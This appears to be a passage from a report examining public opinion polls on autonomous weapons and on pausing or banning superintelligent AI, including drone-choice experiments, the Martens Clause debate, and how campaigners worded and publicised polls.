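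The Ipsos question does fairly well by this standard, but the poll had no comparison that could separate dislike of autonomy from dislike of war. Ipsos could have asked a random half of its sample the same question about remote-controlled drones. The difference between the two halves' answers would have shown how much of the opposition was due to the lack of human control.

The explanations Carpenter collected are some evidence that autonomy itself matters to opponents. She reported in Good Authority in 2014 that three of their four most common themes were humanity, moral conscience and civilians. Many wrote that machines lack empathy or judgement, which isn't an objection to war in general. Carpenter presented these results at a side event during that year's UN talks as a consultant to Article 36, a group associated with the campaign, so she was no longer a complete outsider to the debate.

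### A choice between two drones

*Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) dealt with the problem by making people choose between two weapons. In June 2022, the researchers recruited 999 US adults through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Everyone read about a UN-mandated force fighting the Islamist group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The force had found a suspected training camp in a village, and its commander could attack with either of two drones. A human pilot would choose one drone's target, and a computer program would choose the other's "without further human input". Both drones would keep the UN troops out of danger, and both might mistake civilians for insurgents.

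The researchers then divided people at random into five groups. The control group received no further information, while the other four read data, supposedly from earlier operations, on how often each drone misidentified civilians. Anyone who chose neither drone then had to pick one.

| Group | Risk of misidentifying civilians | Odds of choosing the autonomous drone | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
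| Control | No information | 0.08 | 7% |
| Equal risk | Same for both drones | 0.15 | about 13% |
| Unequal risk | Modestly higher with the human pilot | 1.55 | about 61% |
| Highly unequal risk | Much higher with the human pilot | 1.92 | about 66% |

The fifth group read that the risk was equal and that the officers involved would be accountable for unlawful deaths.

Rosendorf and his co-authors compared the groups with odds ratios. The odds of a choice are the number of people who make it divided by the number who don't. In the control group 7 in 100 chose the autonomous drone and 93 did not, so the odds were 7/93, or about 0.08. An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. Between the equal-risk and unequal-risk groups it was 10.24, meaning that the odds of choosing the autonomous drone were about ten times as high. This doesn't mean that ten times as many people chose it, which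 would be impossible starting from 13%. To turn odds $o$ back into a share of people, the formula is

$$p = \frac{o}{1+o}$$

and odds of 1.55 give 1.55/2.55, or 61%. The last three shares in the table come from applying the published odds ratios to the rounded 7%, so they could be a point or two out. Even so, a modest advantage in accuracy was enough to make the autonomous drone the majority choice.

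The other differences were much smaller. Telling people that the risks were equal roughly doubled the odds compared with the control group, but this is fairly weak evidence because the result disappeared when the researchers weighted the sample or left out people who had misremembered the risk figures. Describing the human-piloted drone as much riskier, instead of modestly riskier, added little, and chance could explain the difference. Even then, about a third of people still chose the human pilot.

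Naming accountable officers had no clear effect, and a repeat with a larger sample gave the same result. Only 8 of the 216 people in the control group mentioned responsibility when they explained their choice. In the Ipsos surveys, more than half of opponents ticked a lack of accountability as a concern, but the difference is probably because Ipsos gave people a list. In a separate survey by the same researchers, 57% agreed that it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but those people were no more likely than others to reject the drone. People seem to recognise accountability as a problem when somebody mentions it, without basing their view on it.

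Because both options were armed drones, a general dislike of war can't explain why 93% of the control group chose the human pilot. But the forced choice only measures which drone people prefer, and someone who prefers the autonomous one may still think that the commander should use neither. The 7% who chose the autonomous drone also don't contradict the 24% of Americans who told Ipsos in 2018 that they supported using autonomous weapons, because a person can accept such weapons and still prefer a pilot when one is available.

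The results also depend on people accepting the risk figures. In a real debate, a defence ministry might announce that its autonomous drones spare civilians, campaigners would dispute the claim, and many people wouldn't know whom to believe, so opinion would probably shift less than in the experiment. People with degrees were also overrepresented, making up 63% of the sample but 48% of the population.

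The result might also depend on the enemy being terrorists, as Millar and Moon's argument would suggest. The same team and a fourth researcher, Anja Dahlmann, tested this in a later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Some respondents read about a terrorist group and others about an aggressive state. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues report in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* that the type of enemy had no significant effect and that people in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk. Support was higher in China than in the other countries. The effect of accuracy is therefore not limited to Americans or to counterterrorism.

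### Objections that better technology could remove

Philosophers and political scientists divide objections to autonomous weapons into contingent and non-contingent ones. A contingent objection, such as "it can't tell a farmer from a fighter", depends on the present limits of the technology and would lose its force if engineers overcame them. A non-contingent objection, such as "a machine should never decide to kill a person", would apply just as much to a perfect machine. Objections about accountability could be of either kind. If the worry is that victims' families will have nobody to sue, a law making commanders liable for whatever their weapons do might settle it. But such a law would make matters worse if the worry is that it is unjust to blame a commander for a machine's decision.

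The distinction matters for campaigners because contingent opposition could fade as weapons improve. The Ipsos results suggest that most opposition would last, since opponents ticked the moral objection more often than technical failures. The drone experiment suggests the opposite. Most people in the control group who chose the human pilot said that a person would make fewer mistakes or that they didn't trust the technology. In a further survey, Rosendorf and his co-authors asked 300 Americans to guess the risk of misidentifying civilians, and the average guess was about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the human-piloted one. So people who hear nothing about accuracy, as in the Ipsos surveys, tend to assume that the machine is less accurate.

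That assumption doesn't explain all of the aversion. People who guessed that the two drones were about equally risky still tended to prefer the pilot. Some wrote that if a drone is going to kill people, a human should do it. In a survey of 1,037 Americans, 41% considered it less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a human pilot to.

Human dignity features heavily in academic arguments against the weapons but seems to matter less to the public. In the same survey, 71% saw no difference in dignity between the two ways of being killed, and nobody in the main experiment used the word when explaining their choice. A month after that experiment, the researchers asked 836 of the participants about dignity, including whether an automated execution machine would violate it more than existing methods. Those who cared more about dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous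 drone, but the link was not significant among people who had read that the human-piloted drone was riskier.

Some of the people who switched drones may have had a moral objection, not only a contingent one. A person can believe that machines shouldn't kill people and still accept it as the lesser evil if it saves a family in the next house. When the experiment made people choose, most put civilian lives first. This is still bad news for a campaign that wants an absolute prohibition, because people may set aside even a moral objection if there is evidence that the weapons save lives.

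### If a rival builds them first

Supporters of AI weapons may be more likely to cite a foreign rival than the weapons' accuracy record. Brookings, a Washington think tank, surveyed 2,000 US internet users in August 2018 and found that support for developing AI for warfare rose from 30% to 45% if adversaries were already doing so. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported a similar pattern. In a poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US non-profit, 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% were in favour, but opinion shifted when the question assumed that another country was working on them.

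Both polls covered AI weapons in general, including many that a human would control, so they are only a rough guide to opinion on autonomous ones. They also assumed a world without a treaty. Someone can want to match a rival and also want an agreement that stops both sides, just as people may support both building missiles and arms control.

### Opinion in 2026

Most of the research above predates the heavy use of drones and AI in recent wars. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) is more recent. It reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, which Ipsos carried out for the researchers between late January and early March with funding from a Bavarian public research institute. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The three non-lethal uses were analysing satellite images,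 recommending evacuation routes and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The three lethal uses were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat and operating a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units" without human intervention.

The table gives average ratings for four of the uses. The last column gives average agreement, also from 1 to 7, with the statement that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control.

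| Country | Analysing satellite images | Identifying air-strike targets | Suggesting attacks | Autonomous lethal defence | Machines should never decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 5.08 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| US | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
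| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |
| Country average | 5.27 | 5.05 | 4.92 | 4.51 | 6.00 |

The autonomous lethal system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average fell below the midpoint only in Britain. Average ratings don't show what percentage of people were opposed, and a deeply divided public could produce an average of 4.31. Comparisons between countries are also rough, because people in different countries may use the scale differently. The ranking of uses within each country is more reliable.

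That order helps answer the objection that people simply dislike war. Jungherr and colleagues found that respondents who were more willing to accept military force rated military AI higher, so attitudes to force affect the answers, as Horowitz suspected. Attitudes to AI mattered even more, and people who saw it as beneficial to society were much more favourable to its military use. But the same people rated all six uses. A general dislike of war or of AI should lower all of the ratings, and it doesn't easily explain why the autonomous lethal system came last everywhere. US respondents, for example, rated a system that carries out attacks by itself half a point lower than one that suggests them.

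The last two columns are hard to reconcile. Americans agreed strongly, at 6.05, that machines should never decide on life and death without human control, yet they rated a system that makes such decisions slightly above the midpoint. People's tendency to agree with survey statements may have inflated the first result. The description of the system was also relatively mild. It called the weapon a defence system, and "enemy units" could suggest tanks more than people. Jungherr and colleagues think that an offensive weapon would probably have brought out the moral objection more strongly. Two questions about almost the same thing gave very different impressions of public opinion, so a campaign and an arms maker could each cite the result that supported its position.

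In France, 28.5% of respondents answered "cannot assess" for all six uses, compared with 6.6% in China. People with stronger moral objections to autonomous weapons were more likely to give no rating, so the averages in the table may slightly overstate how acceptable people find the weapons.

### How much of the Ipsos finding survives

The initial aversion that Ipsos found is robust. Carpenter and Horowitz used different samples and found more opponents than supporters. People offered two drones overwhelmingly chose the one with a pilot, and the autonomous lethal system came last in all nine countries in 2026. The wording of one question or the campaign's sponsorship is very unlikely to explain all of these results.

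Whether most Americans oppose the weapons depends on the poll. In the surveys that asked Americans a similar question between 2013 and early 2021, including the group given no context in Horowitz's experiment, opposition ranged from 45% to 55%.

How firm the opposition is matters more for policy, but the Ipsos figures are little help in judging that. Ipsos told respondents nothing about accuracy, and Americans at least tend to assume that the machine makes more mistakes. Their opposition may well last if they are right, but the drone experiments suggest that many people would come to prefer autonomous weapons if these proved clearly better at sparing civilians. Campaigners can fairly use the 61% as evidence that people dislike the idea, but not as evidence that they would reject such weapons whatever the facts.

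Supporters of the weapons can't claim too much from the experiments either. Neither Horowitz nor Rosendorf and his co-authors tested a weapon more dangerous to civilians than the alternative, and testing one might have pushed opposition well above the Ipsos level. They also measured views on using or developing the weapons, and did not test whether support for a treaty changes. Someone might choose the more accurate drone for a single strike and still want governments to ban autonomous weapons, for fear of an arms race or of what a dictator might do with them.

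## Can a poll show that a weapon offends the public conscience?

The Martens Clause, which appeals to the "dictates of public conscience", gives campaigners a legal reason to commission polls. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so campaigners argue that the clause applies to these weapons and that widespread public revulsion counts against their legality.

### A compromise from 1899

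The clause is named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and jurist at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. The great powers wanted a treaty setting out the rights of occupying armies, but smaller countries feared it would give civilians under occupation too little protection. Martens broke the deadlock by promising that people would keep the protection of international law in cases the treaty didn't cover. The clause said this law resulted from the usages of "civilized nations", "the laws of humanity" and "the requirements of the public conscience". Human Rights Watch's *Heed the Call* (2018) notes that a minority of scholars doubt this was a fair compromise, and one of them thinks Martens was serving an expanding Russian empire. Modern opinion polling began only in the 1930s, so the diplomats can't have had surveys in mind.

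Later treaties widened the clause. Under the Geneva Conventions of 1949, it binds states that withdraw from them. In 1977 an additional protocol to those conventions moved it into the main text, as a general principle for all cases that treaties do not cover. The clause, including its appeal to the public conscience, is also in the preamble of the CCW, the treaty under which diplomats discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva.

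Lawyers still disagree about what the clause does. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University who has argued against autonomous weapons, described three interpretations in a blog post for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2017), the organisation with a mandate to uphold the laws of war:

- On the narrow reading, which powerful states tend to prefer, the clause only reminds states that customary law still applies. Customary law consists of rules that states follow in practice and regard as binding.
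- On the moderate reading, the public conscience can help to interpret existing rules but cannot prohibit anything by itself.
- On the broad reading, which human rights organisations often favour, the public conscience is a source of law, and a weapon that offends it can be illegal without any treaty.

The best argument for the broad reading is that the clause lists custom, humanity and conscience separately, and the last two would be redundant if only custom mattered. But courts have been cautious. When the International Court of Justice considered nuclear weapons in 1996, Britain argued that the clause could not make them illegal unless a customary rule did so. The court confirmed that the clause still applied, but did not conclude that using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in every circumstance. Theodor Meron's *The Martens Clause, Principles of Humanity, and Dictates of Public Conscience*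 (2000) quotes a ruling from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia that took the moderate view. The judges denied that conscience is an independent source of law, but said courts must refer to it when a rule is imprecise. On that view, a poll might help to settle a doubtful case but could not make a weapon illegal.

### What Human Rights Watch made of the polls

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), published a month after the campaign began, contains a short passage on the clause. Its evidence was a survey that Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who supports developing the weapons, had helped to run. More than half of the participants found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take life, in open warfare or in covert operations. Arkin thought the sample was too small for the results to be more than descriptive. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that there was "no consensus"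 and did not claim that such "anecdotal evidence" created binding law. It asked states only to recognise that many people found the weapons unacceptable. The report's summary made a stronger claim, that the weapons would "likely contravene" the clause.

Six years later Human Rights Watch devoted all of *Heed the Call* to the clause. It could now cite Carpenter's American survey, the 2017 Ipsos survey, a Belgian poll and a 2015 survey by the Open Roboethics initiative, a research group. In the last of these, 56% of more than 1,000 people from 54 countries were opposed. But Human Rights Watch wrote that polls alone are "not sufficient measures of the public conscience", partly because people may answer without thinking about morality. It considered experts' statements better evidence, and also counted the positions of governments, 26 of which supported a ban at the time. The Open Roboethics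 initiative also warned against treating any single survey as an accurate measure of the public conscience, in a statement to CCW delegates published in Robohub's *Open Roboethics initiative delivers statement to the United Nations CCW*.

### The argument in four steps

Laid out in full, the argument from polls to a ban runs as follows:

1. The public conscience has legal or moral force.
2. Polls reveal the public conscience.
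3. The polls show that the public opposes autonomous weapons.
4. So states should prohibit autonomous weapons.

Human Rights Watch's full case also draws on experts, governments and the "principles of humanity", so it doesn't rely on this argument alone. Publicity that quotes only a percentage comes much closer to relying on it alone.

The modest claim that conscience has some force is easy to accept. ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) leaves open whether the clause is a binding test or an ethical guideline, but says that concerns about humanity and conscience have prompted states to negotiate treaties on particular weapons. The claim that conscience alone makes a weapon illegal is much harder to defend after the rulings of 1996 and 2000.

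Meron also questioned the assumption that public opinion is humane. Harsh measures against Kosovo's Albanians had wide support in Slobodan Milošević's Serbia, and antisemitism was popular in much of Europe before the Second World War. The clause can only add protection, so a hateful majority couldn't use it to make atrocities legal. But if only humane majorities count as the public conscience, somebody has to decide which majorities are humane. Whether a weapon offends the public conscience then depends mostly on that moral judgement, and the poll only shows how many people share it.

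### Carpenter and Horowitz on conscience and opinion

Good Authority reported in 2014 that opponents of a ban were arguing that public opinion is too fickle, divided and easily manipulated to be a guide to conscience. Horowitz's experiment seemed to support them, because people became more favourable to autonomous weapons when they read about military advantages. He concluded that it was "too early" to argue that public opposition puts the weapons in breach of the Martens Clause.

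Carpenter replied on Duck of Minerva that the experiment had not measured conscience, which she understood as a judgement about what is moral, not what is useful. She argued that telling people a weapon is useful before asking their opinion measures how readily they will depart from their moral views for practical reasons. She compared this with surveys on torture. Some Americans are more willing to support torture if the question describes a ticking bomb and assumes that torture works, but a majority remained opposed throughout George W. Bush's presidency. Carpenter took this as evidence that a moral norm can survive even though some people will make exceptions to it. In a comment below Horowitz's reply, she wrote that he had asked people in his survey "to turn their consciences off".

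Carpenter thought the reasons people gave in her own 2013 survey were better evidence. Opponents tended to cite moral principles, while the vast majority of supporters wanted to protect their own country's forces and had no humanitarian aim. She concluded that public opinion might be split but that the public conscience "clearly favors caution".

Horowitz answered that he had claimed only to test how stable opinion was, not to measure the public conscience. Because opinion could shift with the way a survey presented the weapons, he wanted a high bar for anyone claiming to speak for humanity, including people who claim that a weapon does *not* offend the public conscience.

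Horowitz also denied that a perfectly neutral question was available, because nearly all survey questions, including Carpenter's, frame the issue somehow. Asking for reasons doesn't fully solve the problem, he wrote, because some people can't express their reasons well and moral attitudes are often unconscious. In a longer version of the reply, he questioned Carpenter's definition too, arguing that the clause doesn't say only moral beliefs count as conscience. He added that weighing costs against benefits can be a way of reaching a moral judgement. Excluding such reasoning would require reading the clause as adopting a Kantian ethics in which the likely consequences of an action don't settle whether it is right.

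Carpenter's argument about stability is stronger than Horowitz's, up to a point. A moral conviction can weaken under pressure and still be a moral conviction, and few would survive every hypothetical. Horowitz's point about framing is also less damaging than it sounds, because some questions are much more leading than others. Carpenter's comparison with torture is weaker. Carpenter could point to a lasting majority against torture, but only 48% of Horowitz's group with no added context opposed autonomous weapons.

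Carpenter's division between moral and practical reasons is the most doubtful part of her argument. She treated protecting one's own troops as a practical aim, yet the ICRC lists a military's duty to protect its forces among the ethical arguments for the weapons. She accepted that wanting to protect civilians is a moral reason, and this was the reason that mattered in the drone experiment, where most people who read that the autonomous drone was safer for civilians chose it. They were still making a moral judgement, but it depended on the weapon being safer for civilians, and nobody yet knows whether real autonomous weapons will be. Polls can probably detect widespread moral unease, but they are poor evidence of the public's final judgement.

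### Whose conscience, and how large a majority?

The clause doesn't define which public it means. Meron asked whether it was the public of one side in a war, of both sides, of an alliance or of the whole United Nations. Writing on Duck of Minerva in 2013, Carpenter assumed that diplomats probably meant global opinion, and cautioned that her survey covered only Americans. Sparrow agreed that the relevant public is global but thought there was no reliable way to find out what most of the world thinks about anything. The Ipsos surveys covered more countries than most, but never more than 28, and their samples in several of the largest countries were unrepresentative.

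The clause also sets no threshold for public opposition. A simple majority is the obvious candidate, but the Ipsos average of 61% falls to roughly half when countries are weighted by population. Customary law offers a stricter model, which requires the practice behind a rule to be widespread, representative and consistent. Opposition to autonomous weapons is widespread but not very consistent across countries.

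The word "dictates" also suggests something stronger than disapproval. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology quoted in *Heed the Call*, writes that conscience implies "feeling compelled by, or believing in, a specific moral obligation or duty". Someone who told Ipsos that they "somewhat" opposed the weapons may feel no such obligation. In the 2018 survey, only about 40% of all respondents both opposed the weapons and selected the statement that machines should not be allowed to kill. That figure is closer to Asaro's idea of conscience than the 61% who opposed the weapons, although some people worried about accountability or accidents may also have had moral reasons.

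India is the hardest case for anyone who appeals to a single public conscience, because supporters of killer robots outnumbered opponents there in all three Ipsos surveys. *Heed the Call* gives India's 60% support only in a footnote. If each army were bound by its own country's public conscience, India could use weapons that Sweden could not, and a clause meant to guarantee minimum protection would protect people differently depending on who attacked them. If the public conscience is global, the majority view overrides that of a country with more than a sixth of the world's people.

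A campaigner might reasonably discount India's results because the samples were unrepresentative, but would then have to discount the Chinese majority against the weapons for the same reason. Ipsos never asked supporters why they supported the weapons, so its polls can't show that Indian supporters were thinking about military advantage and not about morality. Some may have believed that the weapons would save lives. India's results are strong evidence against the claim that humanity as a whole finds the weapons abhorrent, though they don't prove that the weapons are acceptable.

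### Debate, experts and governments

Sparrow proposed looking for the public conscience in debate. He distinguished "the conscience of the public", the sum of individual opinions, from "the public conscience", the conclusion people reach through open and inclusive debate. Having to give reasons to convince others can move people from self-interest towards the common good. Asaro similarly recommends looking at public forums where states and individuals try to express their conscience, as well as at scholarship, art and collective action. *War Algorithms in Modern Deliberative Democracies* considers a more formal method, parliamentary technology assessment, in which a legislature has a new technology studied before deciding what to do.

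Debate avoids some weaknesses of polls because people learn about the weapons and hear objections before reaching a view. But it produces no agreed result, and the person who announces its conclusion may have taken part in it. Sparrow himself did not try to show that the debate had gone against autonomous weapons. A poll at least counts the answers of all its respondents, including people who would never attend a meeting in Geneva.

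Experts know more than poll respondents, and Human Rights Watch gave their open letters and statements particular weight. But the experts who sign a letter calling for a ban don't represent all experts. Arkin, for example, supports the weapons. Sparrow worried that experts on new weapons tend to come from the powerful countries developing them and often have close ties to the military. The ICRC looks more widely, to doctors who treat victims, military veterans, religious figures and the victims themselves, all of whom helped to secure earlier weapons bans. It calls polls only a "potential marker" of the public conscience.

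Governments are the most traditional source. Meron thought popular opinion helps form governments' views of what the law requires. He gave the example of the 1998 conference that founded the International Criminal Court, where public opinion was so strong that states made it a war crime to recruit child soldiers, although state practice gave the rule weak support. UN votes are another possible sign. Rupert Ticehurst's *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict* (1997) quotes Sean MacBride's argument that General Assembly resolutions against nuclear weapons expressed the public conscience even if they were not binding.

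However, Human Rights Watch overstated the evidence from governments. Almost every state that spoke at the CCW in April 2018 stressed human control over the use of force, and *Heed the Call* treated this as effectively the same as supporting a ban on weapons without such control. Many governments favour human control but not a ban, as the United States said at the same meeting.

### From conscience to a ban

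Even if a poll clearly showed that people think using the weapons is wrong, it would not show what the law should say. A person could hold that view and still prefer limits on where armies may use the weapons, and against what, to a ban. Human Rights Watch argued that such limits would not stop the weapons from spreading to people with little regard for humane treatment. That may well be true, but it is a prediction about how governments and armed groups behave, which a poll about moral feeling can't confirm.

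Meron thought the clause could not by itself outlaw a weapon except in extreme cases, and that governments were not ready to turn broad appeals to conscience into binding law. He preferred to rely on accepted rules, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters. Appeals to conscience have had more success in persuading states to write new rules. In 1995 CCW members banned lasers designed to blind people before such weapons were established. The ICRC had appealed to the "conscience of humanity" and publicised photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Human Rights Watch's account of that campaign describes expert meetings, speeches and the photographs, but no opinion polls.

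Agreement is harder to reach on autonomous weapons, which are a broad class, than it was on the laser ban, which covered one specific weapon. But the laser ban is a more promising precedent for campaigners than a court case. To persuade governments to negotiate, a poll only has to convince them that many people share the moral objection, not that the weapon is already illegal or that all of humanity rejects it.

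## What did the polls on pausing or banning superintelligence ask, and how were they publicised?

Ipsos asked almost the same question about killer robots three times, but there is no such series on superintelligence. Between 2023 and 2025, polling firms, research groups and campaigners each wrote their own questions about restraining AI. They usually found more support for restraint than opposition, but the proposals ranged from a six-month pause on some projects to a permanent ban.

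### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. YouGov polled Americans about the letter on its own initiative.

On 3 April YouGov (2023) told 20,810 US adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, citing fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". In all, 69% supported a pause (41% strongly and 28% somewhat), 13% opposed one and 18% were not sure.

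After some criticism in the media, YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens about the pause again between 7 and 11 April, using three versions of the question. Support ranged from 57% to 61%. It was 61% with the original wording, 8 points less than in the first poll. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because about 333 people saw each version, which gives a margin of error of a little over 5 points. The letter was no longer fresh news by then. YouGov also asked the question after a long series about ways humanity might end, including nuclear war and asteroids.

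Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found lower support later that month. It recruited 2,444 US adults through Prolific and told them that some technology leaders wanted a pause and others did not. After adjusting the results to match the US population, it estimated that 51% supported a pause, 25% opposed it and 20% were neutral. YouGov continued polling and found 56% support in June and 58% in August, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of polls that the research group updated until early 2024.

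The pause in YouGov's question was limited to six months and to "some kinds" of AI. The question didn't mention superintelligence or suggest that a government might enforce the pause. In March 2023, the British firm Public First had asked Americans about a much stricter proposal, "banning new research into AI". Only 24% thought it was a good idea, and 48% thought it was a bad one. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) concluded that most people supported a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI.

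### Research groups ask about smarter-than-human AI

A ban on *superintelligence* would not affect most AI, so the Public First result doesn't show how people would feel about one. Several years earlier, a 2018 survey of 2,000 US adults for the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University, had asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human (Zhang, 2019). According to AI Impacts, 31% were in favour of developing it and 27% were against, so a large share took neither side. The Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that the median respondent saw a 54% chance of its arriving by 2028.

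The Sentience Institute, a non-profit that studies attitudes to digital minds, asked about a ban early on. Its main survey, AIMS (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience), began in 2021. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports a one-off supplement that surveyed 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023. The sample came from several online panels, and the researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to drop inconvenient results.

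Respondents said how far they agreed with a series of statements. One was "I support banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans", and 63% agreed. Another proposed "a global ban on data centers" large enough to train such systems, and 64% agreed. The researchers also repeated YouGov's question about the six-month pause and found 69% in favour, the same as in YouGov's first poll.

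Pauketat and colleagues calculated the 63% agreement with a ban only among people who had an opinion, as Human Rights Watch did when it turned 62% opposition to killer robots into 75%. If 15% of respondents had no opinion, for example, 63% of the rest would be 54% of the whole sample. The 63% also includes people who only "somewhat" agreed. For the pause question the researchers counted all respondents, which makes the ban look closer in popularity to the pause than it probably was.

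The researchers left "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" undefined because they wanted to see how people reacted to the terms alone. Sentience Institute reported that the median respondent expected AI with general intelligence in two years, but human-level AI and superintelligence in five. Many experts use "general intelligence" and "human-level AI" to mean much the same thing, so respondents were probably guessing at what the terms meant. Some of the 63% may have been reacting mainly to the words "smarter than humans".

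### Campaigners commission their own polls

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a US think tank, launched in August 2023 with the results of a YouGov survey of 1,001 voters, carried out between 18 and 21 July. In *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, the institute was unusually open about its aims, which were to "gauge and shape public opinion", use polls to build relationships with lawmakers and "pressure lawmakers to take action". It also conceded that AI mattered less to voters than other issues.

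Its best-known finding was that 72% of voters preferred to slow down AI development, "compared to just 8%" who preferred to speed it up. Those two numbers seem to come from different questions. AI Impacts lists the wording and results as follows:

| Statement or proposal | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| "We should go slowly and deliberately" (after brief arguments) | 82% | 8% |
| "We should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence" | 72% | 12% |
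| It would be good if AI progress "was stopped or significantly slowed" | 62% | 26% |
| "A legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" | 49% | 25% |

In the first two rows, the figure against is the share of people who chose a statement in favour of moving faster. The press release used the 72% from the second row and apparently the 8% from the first. Reporters didn't all use the same pair of numbers. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* reported that 82% of voters wanted to slow down, while The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* gave the figure as 72%.

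The last row was the most relevant to legislation because it was the only one of the four that involved legal force. Support fell just short of a majority, though supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to one. The launch release did not mention this figure, which was publicly available in the full results, though few readers of a press release check those.

The release also made mild answers sound firm. It said that 76% of voters "believe" AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. According to AI Impacts, respondents had rated their concern about such a threat, and 33 of the 76 percentage points came from people who were only "somewhat concerned". People can be somewhat concerned about a danger they think is improbable.

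ControlAI has commissioned similar polls in Britain. YouGov carried out the first on 18 and 19 October 2023, and ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reported that 60% supported an international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI. In the same poll, 74% agreed that public policy should aim to prevent AI from rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities, and 60% agreed that it should prevent AI from acquiring them at all. Slowing the growth of AI capabilities was supported by 57% and opposed by 24%. A ban on superhuman AI was at least as popular as slowing AI down, which makes sense if people like the AI they already use and worry about superhuman AI instead.

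The second poll, of 2,344 UK adults on 16 and 17 January 2025, gave very similar figures. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 60% supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans, and 73% favoured "halting the quick development of superintelligence". The last phrase could mean stopping development altogether or only slowing it down. The 2023 results suggest the second reading, since the figures that year were 74% for "rapidly" and 60% for "outright". If so, about one Briton in eight would accept superintelligence as long as it was developed slowly.

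ControlAI's summaries paraphrase most of the questions and often leave out how many people were opposed or unsure. In one comparison, respondents chose between "the current unregulated approach" and a government-supervised framework "designed to prevent potential dangers". If YouGov used anything like those words, few people would have picked the first option. The January poll also covered testing by a government body, legal liability, licences and monitoring of large computing clusters, all of which had at least 71% support. The proposed ban on smarter-than-human AI had the least support of any measure in ControlAI's summary.

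The headline was about the ban, though. Perrigo (2025), in *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI*, presented the poll as an exclusive for the US magazine *TIME* and added that the public wanted far stricter rules than its government did. The article appeared on 6 February, days before an international AI summit in Paris. ControlAI had released its 2023 poll a week before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had timed its 2019 YouGov poll in the same way.

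Both ControlAI and the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute stressed that agreement crossed party lines. In the US poll, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned about the threat to humanity. ControlAI told politicians that neither major British party "risks alienating a meaningful portion of its electorate" by adopting AI safety policies. This message suits a new issue, because legislators unsure how voters feel may want reassurance more than pressure.

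### How the Future of Life Institute's poll worked

The Future of Life Institute's own poll is the most detailed and widely quoted of the group. Bryson Gillette, a US communications and public affairs firm with a research arm, interviewed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, contacting them by text message and through an online panel. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes all the respondents as "randomly selected", but doesn't give the number from each source. Picking panel members at random doesn't make them a random sample of Americans, and the stated margin of error of 2.2 points doesn't account for weighting.

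The report is a set of slides without the questionnaire, and the slides follow this order:

1. People's knowledge and use of AI, with a quiz about what AI can already do
2. A description of "expert-level AI" and ratings of its benefits and risks, then the same for "superhuman AI"
3. When such systems will arrive, and how likely they are to cause harm
4. Who should control development, and which approaches to regulation people support
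5. Whether and how developers should build each kind of AI
6. Where people get information about AI and whom they trust

The firm confirms that people read the description of expert-level AI before rating its benefits and risks. The order of the other parts is less certain, because the slides may present the questions in a different order from the survey. If the interviews followed the slides, respondents had rated 13 benefits and 12 risks, including the "potential extinction of humanity", before giving the answers that made the headlines. They would then have just spent several minutes thinking about advanced AI, which few Americans have done.

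The descriptions are fairly balanced. Expert-level AI would "perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks", such as diagnosing patients and teaching university courses. Superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". Most of its listed abilities are attractive, such as solving problems that mathematicians have failed to solve for centuries, but it could also "outmaneuver human organizations". Each description ends by mentioning both proponents and critics.

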